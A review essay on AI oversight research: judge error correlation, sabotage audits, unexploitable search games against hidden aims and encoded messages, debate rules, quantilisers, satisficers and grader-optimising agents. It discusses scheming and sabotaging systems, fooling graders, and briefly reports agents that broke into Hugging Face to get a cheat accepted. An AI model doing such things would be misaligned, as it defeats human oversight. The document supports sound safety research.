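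Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out. Researchers could give agents problems from research projects that are finished, so the right answers are known, but too recent to be in the agents' training data. They could also use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and test which review methods help the non-experts most. Or one team could use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team could try to find them with the help of other agents.

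### Ten papers with the same assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it correctly reports its findings and their uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. Together they look convincing, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that the system is scheming is 50% before anyone has read the papers. A harmless system would pass every test. A scheming system would pass each test half the time if the theory is right, and would pass them all if it is wrong. If the theory is certain to be right, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%, but if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, they reduce it only to about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure, while one equally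 informative paper that doesn't depend on the theory would nearly halve it.

Checking papers in pairs may not reveal such a connection. Suppose each of three papers is wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong gives no information about either of the others. The number of wrong papers could still always be odd, in which case all three would be wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new generation of agents learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible may turn out to be wrong at the same time.

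If an agent picked out a few key papers for people to read, they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose that agents instead write a few new papers that summarise what a large body of research has found. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the summaries alone, and its success would measure how much the summaries had preserved. An accurate summary would still repeat any mistake that all the original papers share.

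In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors among ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This agrees with a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation. By the same formula, a hundred judges with that correlation would provide only about as much information as 4.6 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

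Better judges may not be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models did so substantially more often when both were accurate overall, or when they shared a developer or basic design.

People's biases also produce shared errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple methods help people supervise AI systems. They found that participants probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

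### When a system chooses its errors

A misaligned system could choose which errors to make. Learning theory usually guarantees that a system is right with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε, and UK AISI points out that the theory treats the remaining failures as random. Suppose a system answers 99% of 10,000 questions correctly, and 50 of the questions concern security. If the errors are random, the system gets an average of 0.5 security questions wrong. A system that chose its errors could get all 50 wrong and every other question right, which would make it 99.5% accurate.

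*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested how well reviewers detect deliberate errors, in an experiment similar to the two-team test that Bowkis and colleagues proposed. Three to six people audited each transcript, and in their combined reports they at least partly identified 17 of the 33 planted acts of sabotage. Two leading AI models, each auditing every transcript twice, also identified 17. With half credit for partial identification, the people scored 47.0% and the models 42.4% and 45.5%.

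The AI auditors did this even though they couldn't run their own experiments, and developers could afford many more AI audits. But each group missed nearly half of the sabotage, and sabotage might be much rarer in practice than in the test. If only one project in 1,000 were sabotaged, an auditor who flagged half of the sabotaged projects and a tenth of the honest ones would be wrong about 99.5% of the flagged projects. Developers would also have to trust the AI auditors, or design a process that stays safe even if an auditor is untrustworthy.

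### The exploitable search problem

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, look for a defence that doesn't require anyone to recognise the harm. They consider tasks such as programming or research advice, which have many good solutions and where no single mistake is catastrophic. Among the solutions that earn full reward, a misaligned system could choose one that serves a purpose of its own. For example, if 20 yes-or-no details of a program have no effect on its reward, about a million versions earn the same reward. If one of them serves a hidden aim, a system that chose at random would produce it about once in a million tries, while a system with that aim could produce it every time.

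In the formal version, a system A receives an input x and returns an output A(x). A known reward function R gives each pair of input and output a score between 0 and 1, and μ is the probability distribution of inputs. Finding the output with the highest reward is usually infeasible, so Pfau and Irving compare the system with A\*, a system whose average reward is nearly the best possible. They want to prevent a misaligned system from doing either of these things while it earns a high average reward:

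- optimising a secret second reward function, S
- using its choice among outputs to convey extra information, z, that has nothing to do with the task

Preventing the hidden message would also roughly prevent the hidden aim, because a system with little control over which solution it returns can't steer its choices towards another goal. The definition based on messages also has the advantage that it can be used without knowing what S is. Any solution must earn an average reward within a small margin of A\*'s.

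### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

One defence is to make the system choose at random among good solutions. *Maximum-entropy* training rewards a system for varying its outputs as well as for earning a high score. In one version, the ideal system produces each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so it can't choose outputs to encode a hidden message. But Pfau and Irving expect finding this ideal system to be intractable in most cases, so a proof about the ideal system doesn't show that a trained one is safe.

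A system that falls short of the ideal can vary its outputs in ways that don't matter. Suppose a program has 100 variables with two possible names each, and one yes-or-no choice that affects security. Entropy, which measures variety, can be at most 101 bits. A system that picks every name at random but always makes the same security choice has 100 bits of entropy, or 99% of the maximum.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to search for loopholes in regulations. Rewarding variety or penalising movement away from the starting model made little difference to what the models found. But the reward itself encouraged the search for loopholes, so the experiment didn't test whether variety can block an aim that the visible reward doesn't favour.

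Another idea, from theoretical computer science, uses a hash function, which turns any output into a random-looking string of k bits. The user picks the function at random and accepts only outputs whose string is all zeros. Each additional bit rules out about half of the remaining good solutions, so the user can increase k until the reward starts to fall. By then few good solutions are left, so the system has little choice among them.

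The difficulty is finding an output that qualifies. With k = 20, about one output in a million qualifies, so trial and error would take about a million attempts. Pfau and Irving estimate that real tasks could need a k in the thousands, because long programs contain many details that don't affect the reward. At k = 1,000, trial and error would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts, and no efficient method is known.

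### A game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving therefore propose a game that would give a system a reason to vary its outputs. It works as follows:

1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's classifier doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output with a similar reward that his classifier doesn't label evil.

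The label may have nothing to do with real harm. Suppose a task has four solutions with full reward. Bob's best classifier accepts just one of them, chosen at random, so Alice wins only if she picks the same one, which has a probability of 25%. If she produced one solution 70% of the time, Bob could accept whichever of the other three she produced least often, and she would win at most 10% of the time. If Bob accepted one solution more often than the others, Alice would choose that one. With unlimited computing power, both therefore choose uniformly at random at equilibrium.

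To argue from random choice to safety, Pfau and Irving make the *symmetric solutions assumption*, that near every bad output there is a good output with a similar visible reward. It would hold, for example, if every bad output were a good one with a few subtle flaws that someone could remove without losing much reward. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good at equilibrium.

This conclusion requires each bad output to have its own good neighbour. Suppose a program can contain any combination of three subtle flaws, none of which changes its reward. Only one of the eight possible versions has no flaws. Every bad version can be repaired into that one, but Alice would produce it only an eighth of the time. Pfau and Irving say that a more detailed analysis would have to define "near". It would also have to rule out cases in which many bad outputs share a good neighbour.

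With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same result as ideal maximum-entropy training. Pfau and Irving hope it would work better than that training when computing power is limited, because Bob could choose from a small set of classifiers. Each classifier might be a short instruction in ordinary language, such as to base the answer on a particular paper. An output would count as evil if a language model assigned it a lower probability with the instruction than without it. Few short instructions describe an arbitrary renaming of variables, so the game would mostly not reward that kind of variety. If short enough instructions could describe every property that matters for safety, training might need exponentially less time than rewarding variety in every word. But this benefit depends on Bob's cooperation, and if he shares Alice's hidden aims, the two might work together to avoid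 exploring.

### Objections to the game

Ryan Greenblatt objected that the game could make a harmless system worse. If Bob's classifiers can detect harmful features, he can probably also reverse them to label everything harmless as evil. He would use the reversed classifiers against an Alice who was always harmless, so she would have to be harmful about half the time to avoid losing. Greenblatt saw no way to reduce the harm from half of all cases to almost none.

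The reply was that Bob does better with narrow classifiers, and that reversing a narrow classifier makes it broad. If Alice is harmless, most features she rarely produces have nothing to do with safety, so Bob would mainly push her towards harmless variety. If she has a hidden aim, he would favour classifiers that her outputs rarely satisfy when they serve that aim, which would limit how often she could pursue it.

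How much this achieves depends on what safety requires:

- *Avoiding repetition*: Alice must cover nearly all reasonable answers, such as the experiments that a request for research ideas could lead to.
- *Preventing coordination*: Alice may make harmful choices, but they mustn't all serve the same hidden aim.
- *Preventing harm altogether*: the total probability of harmful outputs must be low.

The game might prevent coordination without preventing all harm. Suppose a hidden plan succeeds only if five separate answers all serve it, and the game limits each answer's chance of doing so to 10%. If the choices are independent, the plan succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. But even according to the reply, the game probably can't prevent all harm from hidden weaknesses in code, because Bob would need many more classifiers that enforce good behaviour than could be expected.

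Another objection was that one of the main examples doesn't fit the problem. Pfau and Irving describe an AI adviser that gives sound advice on research but never mentions important things the researchers have overlooked. Reviewers who compared its answer with one that did mention them would prefer the more complete answer if they could recognise the gap. The adviser would then be losing reward, so this would be a case of deliberate underperformance. Debate might turn this into the problem of getting a system to try its best arguments. That still leaves harm that reviewers can't recognise even after a good explanation, and harm that builds up over many steps when nobody sees all of them together.

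Pfau and Irving's proposal is theoretical, and they called for experiments. One test would use the game to train a model that had already learned to write insecure code. It would be good evidence for the method if the rate of security flaws returned to normal after a number of training steps proportional to the number of insecure examples. UK AISI also wants to compare the game with maximum-entropy training and KL penalties on tasks that include a known hidden aim.

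### Staying close to human behaviour

Greenblatt preferred to penalise a system for producing outputs that a human expert would be unlikely to produce. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of his ideas, explains how to do this with a KL penalty relative to an AI model that imitates people. The penalty is about 21 nats for a scheme so elaborate that a person would produce it by chance once in a billion attempts, but only about 2.3 nats for a harmful omission that people make one time in ten. The method is therefore better suited to blocking elaborate schemes than ordinary mistakes that a system makes on purpose.

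The imitating model must be trustworthy. This is fairly easy to ensure on tasks with very short answers, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. People label a random 1% of a billion tasks, and training quickly removes deliberate failures on those. The model can't tell which tasks people labelled, so by the write-up's estimate it fails deliberately on at most about one task in ten million.

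Longer answers are harder, because a model may recognise that it wrote the beginning of an answer itself and conclude that it isn't in training. The proposed remedy is to have people write continuations of about 200 words to answers the model began, and to train the model on them. By the write-up's estimate, this costs less than ten times as much as having people write full answers. Robotics and other fields already use much the same method, called DAgger, to stop small errors from accumulating when a machine imitates an expert.

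The reply to Greenblatt was that his method needs a constant supply of human answers and makes it hard to exceed human ability. The write-up accepts that pure imitation can't discover new ways of reasoning, and that developers may need reinforcement learning even to reach human level. Penalising departures from an ordinary pretrained model would be cheaper, but that model might be much less capable than people, or have hidden aims itself.

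Cohen, Hutter and colleagues raise a more basic problem in *RL but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A cautious imitator is unsure what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions that the person would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, the penalty for taking it is only 4.6 nats, and a system will take it if the reward is large enough. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

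### Judges who are wrong on an unknown share of questions

Debate is still vulnerable to selected errors, because trained debaters may learn to ask the questions that a human judge gets wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a rule that would work without knowing which questions those are. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues against her. Bob may name a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

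With unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive errors in any such set. Suppose ε is 1%. If her claim depends on a single answer to a kind of question that makes up 0.6% of μ, Bob can overturn it. If it needs any two of three answers to be right, and each comes from a different kind of question that makes up 0.6% of μ, Bob would have to reject 1.2% of μ to defeat her, so she wins. The rule ensures that a limited number of the judge's errors can't decide the debate in Alice's favour, although it doesn't identify those errors.

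The protection depends on the choice of μ. μ could describe the questions people normally answer or the questions trained debaters ask. If a judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, debaters could still learn to ask almost only those questions, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In both cases, the judge's error rate remains an assumption.

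Bob also can't list every rejected question, because there are far too many. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins, and ask Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to his saved state after every answer, so he can't adjust his answers to the course of the debate. To check that he doesn't reject too often, the developers ask him about random questions from μ. For example, if he rejects none of 300, his true rejection rate is very probably below 1%. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal about the debate in advance. Irving considers building up Cliff's choices as the debate proceeds, but different branches may raise overlapping questions, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the permitted rejections among the branches.

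Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers. He also feared that the rule would reject too much. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops, and the judge can reliably answer such questions. Questions relevant to that program make up a tiny share of questions about all programs, so Bob can reject every one of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the judge. The same could happen with any narrow subject, even if the judge never makes a mistake about it.

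Irving replied that large teams of experts can sometimes produce more accurate answers than the judge, and that comparing the judge's answers with theirs would give some idea of ε if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then reduce it slightly. He acknowledged that this would set ε according to competitiveness rather than safety. If debates stay useful only when ε is below 1%, but the judge is wrong about 3% of questions, debaters could still exploit many of the judge's errors.

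## Limiting the search for high scores

When reviewers can't recognise every bad plan, developers can still limit how strongly a search favours high scores. The best-known method is the quantiliser, which picks a plan at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. Her motivating example is an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantiliser with human traders' behaviour as its base distribution would trade like a very good human trader, because it would rarely pick plans that no human trader would try.

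### The bound and its proof

Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution. A quantiliser gives each plan in the top fraction the probability D(a)/q and gives the plans below it none. A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is at most D(a)/q. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and h(a) is never negative, then

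expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

For q = 1%, the multiplier is 100. If a plan from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a plan from the quantiliser has at most a one in 10,000 chance. If the base distribution's chance is one in a thousand, the bound is one in ten, which is far too high for a disaster.

The proof doesn't require anyone to know which plans are harmful. The risk reaches the bound only if all the harmful plans are in the top 1%. If they are equally common at every score, the quantiliser is exactly as dangerous as the base distribution.

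Best-of-n has the same cap with n in place of 1/q, because a plan can't win more often than it appears among the n candidates. With q = 1%, the quantiliser's plan scores higher than 99.5% of the base distribution on average, compared with about 99% for best-of-100, which has the same cap but sometimes draws 100 mediocre candidates. No method with the same cap has a higher average score than the quantiliser, because it gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the cap allows. The cap is stricter than a KL penalty, which may let a one-in-a-billion answer become common. A 1% quantiliser would give that answer at most one time in ten million.

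### What the bound assumes

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The comparison works only if someone has a heap with few rotten apples. The paper questions where such a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. Lowering q also appears to improve the results, possibly until a sudden failure.

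Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out how small q can safely be. He treats a plan's performance as the sum of its proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k under the base distribution, the quantiliser's expected performance is at least the average proxy score of the top fraction q, minus k/q. The table applies this bound to invented scores.

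| Top fraction (q) | Average score | Guarantee if k = 0.01 | If k = 0.1 | If k = 1 | If k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 50 | 49.99 | 49.9 | 49 | 45 |
| 10% | 70 | 69.9 | 69 | 60 | 20 |
| 1% | 80 | 79 | 70 | −20 | −420 |
| 0.1% | 85 | 75 | −15 | −915 | −4,915 |

The best guarantee comes from picking among the top 1% if hidden harm is small, among the top 10% if k = 1, and from imitating the base distribution if k = 5. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes that quantilising is best only if some fairly common actions do much better than imitation.

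The guarantee gets much weaker if the hidden part can also be positive. Suppose 1% of plans have a hidden harm of 99 and the rest have a hidden benefit of 1, so the hidden part averages zero over the base distribution. If the harmful plans have the highest scores, a 1% quantiliser picks only those and loses 99 points. Carey proves that if neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms are limited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes such limits as unrealistic in general, because an AI system's actions could bring astronomical benefits or harms.

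Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad proxies. In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach a finishing line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot had to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations did better on the true objective.

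Imitating all the demonstrations was a harder baseline to beat. A quantiliser did substantially better only in Hopper, by learning from the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, and it applies to an exact quantiliser, whereas the quantilisers tested were networks trained on samples, and the top 1% of 380 demonstrations is only about four games.

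### Hard tasks

The cap limits good plans as well as harmful ones. If a plan from the base distribution solves a task one time in 1,000, a 1% quantiliser solves it at most one time in ten. To succeed half the time, the quantiliser needs a q of 0.2% or less, which makes the bound on harm at least 500 times the base harm. If only one plan in a billion works, the multiplier is at least 500 million. With a base harm of one in a million, the bound is then far above 1 and gives no protection.

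The risk therefore depends on how common harmful plans are compared with successful ones. If q equals the share of plans that are acceptable, the quantiliser picks at random among the acceptable plans, and its chance of picking a bad one is the share of those plans that are bad. In the base-conversion example, this chance is 10% for generator X and 90% for generator Y. Lowering q further doesn't change either figure, because all the acceptable programs have the same score.

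A language model trained on human text could supply the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking such a model to describe how a good and extremely capable person would do the task. With a very small q, however, the top answers might imitate people more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI system posing as a brilliant biologist. The essay concludes that a quantiliser becomes more dangerous the more its power exceeds that of the underlying model.

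Picking the best of a million answers also takes a million times the computation of writing one, but it provides only about 20 bits of selection, as much as 20 yes-or-no choices. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* predicts that developers will gain more ability per dollar from larger models and longer training than from this kind of search. One reader replied that developers could avoid repeating the search by training a second model on the selected answers, and that quantilisers were never meant to be safer than the model they start from. The reader thought the bigger danger was that the training text itself isn't safe.

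Another suggestion is to avoid the sampling by training the quantiliser against a second system that looks for kinds of harm the quantiliser causes much more often than the base distribution does. This protects only against harm that the second system can learn to recognise. Taylor also proposed quantilisers that have a low impact only in a restricted domain, which might allow more power elsewhere. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that this seems to lead to the same algorithm, and its author could not see where the improvement came from.

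### Repeated decisions

Small risks add up over many decisions. If the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster per decision and q = 1%, the bound is one in 10,000 per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the bound allows one disaster on average, while the base distribution would have about a 1% chance of causing any.

Harm can also come from a combination of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires five particular steps, and a person would take each one 1% of the time, independently. The base distribution produces all five once in ten billion attempts. A 1% quantiliser that chooses each step separately could take all five every time, if each one has the highest score at its stage. If it chose a whole five-step plan at once, it would take that sequence at most once in 100 million attempts.

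In a more extreme example, a system buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each trade as a one or a zero and, after a million trades, runs the resulting sequence as a program. A coin toss would pick either option half the time, so no single trade is unusual, but together the trades could encode a dangerous AI system.

Choosing whole courses of action at once protects against such combinations but allows far less optimisation. A 1% quantiliser gets fewer than seven bits of selection for the entire course of action, rather than for each step. There is an efficient algorithm for quantilising repeated decisions, but it assumes that the costs of the separate decisions are independent.

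### Taking the first acceptable plan

A simpler rule is to draw plans independently and take the first one whose score passes a threshold. This gives the same result as a quantiliser whose q is the share of plans that pass, so it has the same bound. The user chooses the threshold instead of q, and a higher threshold means a smaller q. The rule works only if most acceptable plans are good.

The protection comes from the random draws, which a *satisficer* in the broader sense need not use. It can pick any plan whose expected score reaches the threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that such a system could choose to become a maximiser. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so if any strategy reaches the threshold, becoming a maximiser does too. For a system that can rewrite its own code, this may also be easier than working out a complicated strategy.

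In an example from the discussion, Sally is on a game show and is content with an expected prize of nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round, where she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the nine, which raises her expected prize to nine. Becoming a maximiser is therefore the only plan that meets her threshold.

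Some readers objected that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the nine paperclips. She would then not have to rewrite herself, but she would act just as a maximiser would. Others pointed out that a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change. Since it has no reason to avoid changing either, whether it does depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans.

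A third suggestion was to cap the score, so that having more than nine paperclips scores no higher than having nine. Such a system would no longer gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips. But it would still be a maximiser, with a reason to keep increasing its certainty that it has nine, for instance by counting them endlessly. A satisficer could also build a separate maximiser to do the work, and that system might continue after the satisficer's goal was met.

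MIRI answers that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilise. If a person would build one only once in a million attempts, a 1% quantiliser does so at most once in 10,000. The argument depends on how often people actually build maximisers. Programmers routinely write optimisation software, so a base distribution that imitates them may include such plans quite often. A uniform base distribution doesn't protect against power-seeking either, since Turner and Tadepalli showed that quantilisers of that kind also tend to seek power.

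*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a different approach, in which the system makes the expected value of some variable equal to a target instead of as high as possible. A system with a target of nine expected paperclips would have no reason to aim for ten. But the system could also meet its target exactly by building a powerful maximiser with a target of its own, so these designs still need a safe way to choose among the plans that meet the target.

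### Early stopping

Early stopping limits how long a search runs, for example by fixing the number of candidates or ending training after a set number of steps. It assumes that true value rises at first and that someone can tell roughly where it peaks.

For example, suppose 1% of plans are good and score 8, one in 100,000 is harmful and scores 10, and the rest are harmless but useless and score 5. Best-of-100 returns a good plan 63% of the time, and best-of-500 about 99% of the time, with a 0.5% risk of a harmful one. Best-of-100,000 returns a harmful plan 63% of the time. Sampling about 500 to 1,000 plans works well, but this can't be seen from the scores alone, because the highest score keeps rising as more plans are sampled.

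*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with an ideal n can do as well as any method, but only under strict conditions on how well the starting model covers high-quality answers. Under more realistic conditions it falls short of the best possible guarantee, and with a large n it is vulnerable to reward hacking.

The right stopping point varies a great deal in practice. Among the reward models that did badly in Gui and colleagues' programming tests, one worked best with two candidates and three others with no selection. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but it often stops too early.

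Developers who can measure true value on a small scale can use those measurements to decide when to stop optimising the proxy, but they then have to avoid optimising the measurements too. If they save 100 versions of a model during training and keep the one that does best on a second test, they have run a best-of-100 selection on that test. A small number of comparisons does little harm, but the winning version's score overstates how good it is, so they need a third test to measure its quality.

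### Pessimistic scoring

Pessimistic scoring lowers a plan's score when the proxy's estimate is likely to be wrong, then uses the adjusted scores to choose a plan. The usual version replaces the estimated score with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true score probably exceeds.

One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models. Suppose three of them score a familiar kind of answer 7, 8 and 9, and a strange one 2, 9 and 16. The strange answer has the higher average (9 against 8), but a pessimistic rule that compares the lowest scores picks the familiar answer (7 against 2).

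*From Curiosity to Caution* applies this principle to best-of-n. In its experiments, the pessimistic method kept improving as n increased, while ordinary best-of-n eventually got worse. An earlier approach was so cautious that it rejected better answers that were only slightly unusual. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a method based on rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates at random, with odds that depend on their scores, instead of always taking the top one. The paper proves that the method's performance is optimal and doesn't fall as n grows.

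Neither result shows that the chosen answers are safe. Performance that never falls can still level off at a poor standard if the reward model is wrong about ordinary answers. Pessimism works only if errors look unfamiliar, or at least if the reward models disagree about them. Three reward models trained on the same human judgements may all give a false but flattering answer a high score, in which case the penalty is close to zero. Errors that a system learned from reviewers' approval are especially likely to look familiar, because training kept the ones that convinced reviewers.

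A search that filters out unsafe plans still needs such limits. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers the case where both the reward model and the safety check are imperfect. Suppose 10% of candidates pass the check, and one candidate in 1,000 passes although it is unsafe. Then 1% of the plans left after filtering are unsafe. If these also have the highest rewards, choosing the best of 1,000 filtered plans will almost always select an unsafe one. The paper proposes limiting how much selection can increase the probability of any plan that passes the filter. If no plan can become more than ten times as likely, at most 10% of the chosen plans are unsafe. This is far lower than without the limit, but still a hundred times the share of unsafe plans that pass the check among all the original candidates.

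### Systems that aim for a grader's approval

All these methods leave the system searching for high scores. A 2022 argument is that developers shouldn't build systems with that aim at all. It concerns designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only goal is a high score. If the developers want diamonds, the grader might predict how many diamonds each plan will produce. An actor that works exactly as intended then looks for plans with high predictions, including plans that fool the grader, whether or not they produce any diamonds. The developers would therefore have to defend the grader against the actor they built.

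In the argument's example, two children have a mother who wants them to do well at school. One cares only about what she would judge to be hard work, and so has a reason to learn to deceive her. The other cares about working hard. When friends start discussing a video game before a maths lesson, the second child expects the conversation to be distracting later and walks away. This child also makes and compares plans, but doesn't search for the one that would get the highest possible rating.

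This objection concerns what the trained system wants, so it doesn't rule out using grades during training. It also doesn't apply to systems that can choose only among a few actions or from a list of plans that people have already approved. For richer choices, the estimated chance that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor is about 95%. If the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor, the estimate is still about 90%.

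The proposed alternative is to train systems that value the goal itself. For example, a system that values diamonds can still make mistakes but has a reason to avoid them, whereas a system that values high grades has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. The values of a system trained this way wouldn't have to be perfect, just as people can love their families without an exact definition of love.

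Critics replied that developers have no reliable way to instil the right value either. If they accidentally reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the system may come to value pictures. Similarly, a child meant to value hard work might instead value difficult courses, and take harder and harder ones while their grades fall. The system would be pursuing its own goal honestly, but to the developers it would again be looking for plans that score well by the wrong standard. Considering only two or three plans doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on what produced those plans.

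Defenders answered that a grader-based design works only if the actor cares about the grades and the grader withstands everything the actor can think of. A system with direct values only has to care about the right thing. The main critic thought that both difficulties come from a deeper one, judging a system's plans accurately, and that solving it might make either design work. Both sides eventually agreed that it isn't obvious which design is better. The defender still found direct values more promising, while the critic preferred graders when people don't yet know what they want, since a grader can later change its standards.

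Another critic thought the argument applies mainly to simple, fixed graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader that combined a billion learned patterns could lose a few of them without much effect on its scores, and could also give lower scores to plans that looked suspicious.

No experiment compares the two designs directly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and spent days trying to make a scorer accept their cheat behaved much as a system that valued its score would, but the incident doesn't show whether they did value it. If a system does value its score, a quantiliser or an early stop only limits how far it can pursue a high score, and that limit has to hold for every action the system can take.

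### When a weaker search helps

Whether limiting a search helps depends on how the harmful plans score. The table extends the earlier example, in which 1% of candidates are good and score 8. In the first case, one candidate in 100,000 is harmful and scores 10. In the second, 2% are harmful and score 8, the same as the good ones. The threshold is 8 in both cases, and the percentages in the table are the chance of ending up with a harmful plan.

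| Method | Harmful plans rare, with the highest scores | Harmful plans common, with the same scores as good ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100,000 | 63% | 67% |
| Best-of-500 | 0.5% | 67% |
| Quantiliser with q = 1% | 0.1% | 67% |
| First acceptable plan | 0.1% | 67% |
| First acceptable plan, after a better check rejects 90% of harmful plans | 0.01% | 17% |
| First acceptable plan, from a generator that writes good plans ten times as often | 0.01% | 17% |

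In the first case, a weaker search removes nearly all the risk. A search that chose at random from the top 1% of plans but skipped the top 0.01% would do even better, because it would never return a harmful plan. In the second case, limiting the search makes no difference, and only a better check or generator helps.

Limiting the search can make the result worse. If the good plans in the second case scored 9 and the harmful ones still scored 8, the first acceptable plan would be harmful 67% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 500 would be harmful only about 0.7% of the time. Harder selection also makes bad plans rarer when errors are normally distributed and don't depend on true value.

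Developers can tell which case they are in by sampling plans from several score ranges and examining them with a more careful check than the one used in the search. If the share of bad plans rises with the score, they have a reason to stop the search earlier. If the share is high at every score, they need to improve the check or the generator instead. A few hundred plans are enough to reveal the second problem, but not a flaw that affects one plan in 100,000, which is the kind a strong search is most likely to find.
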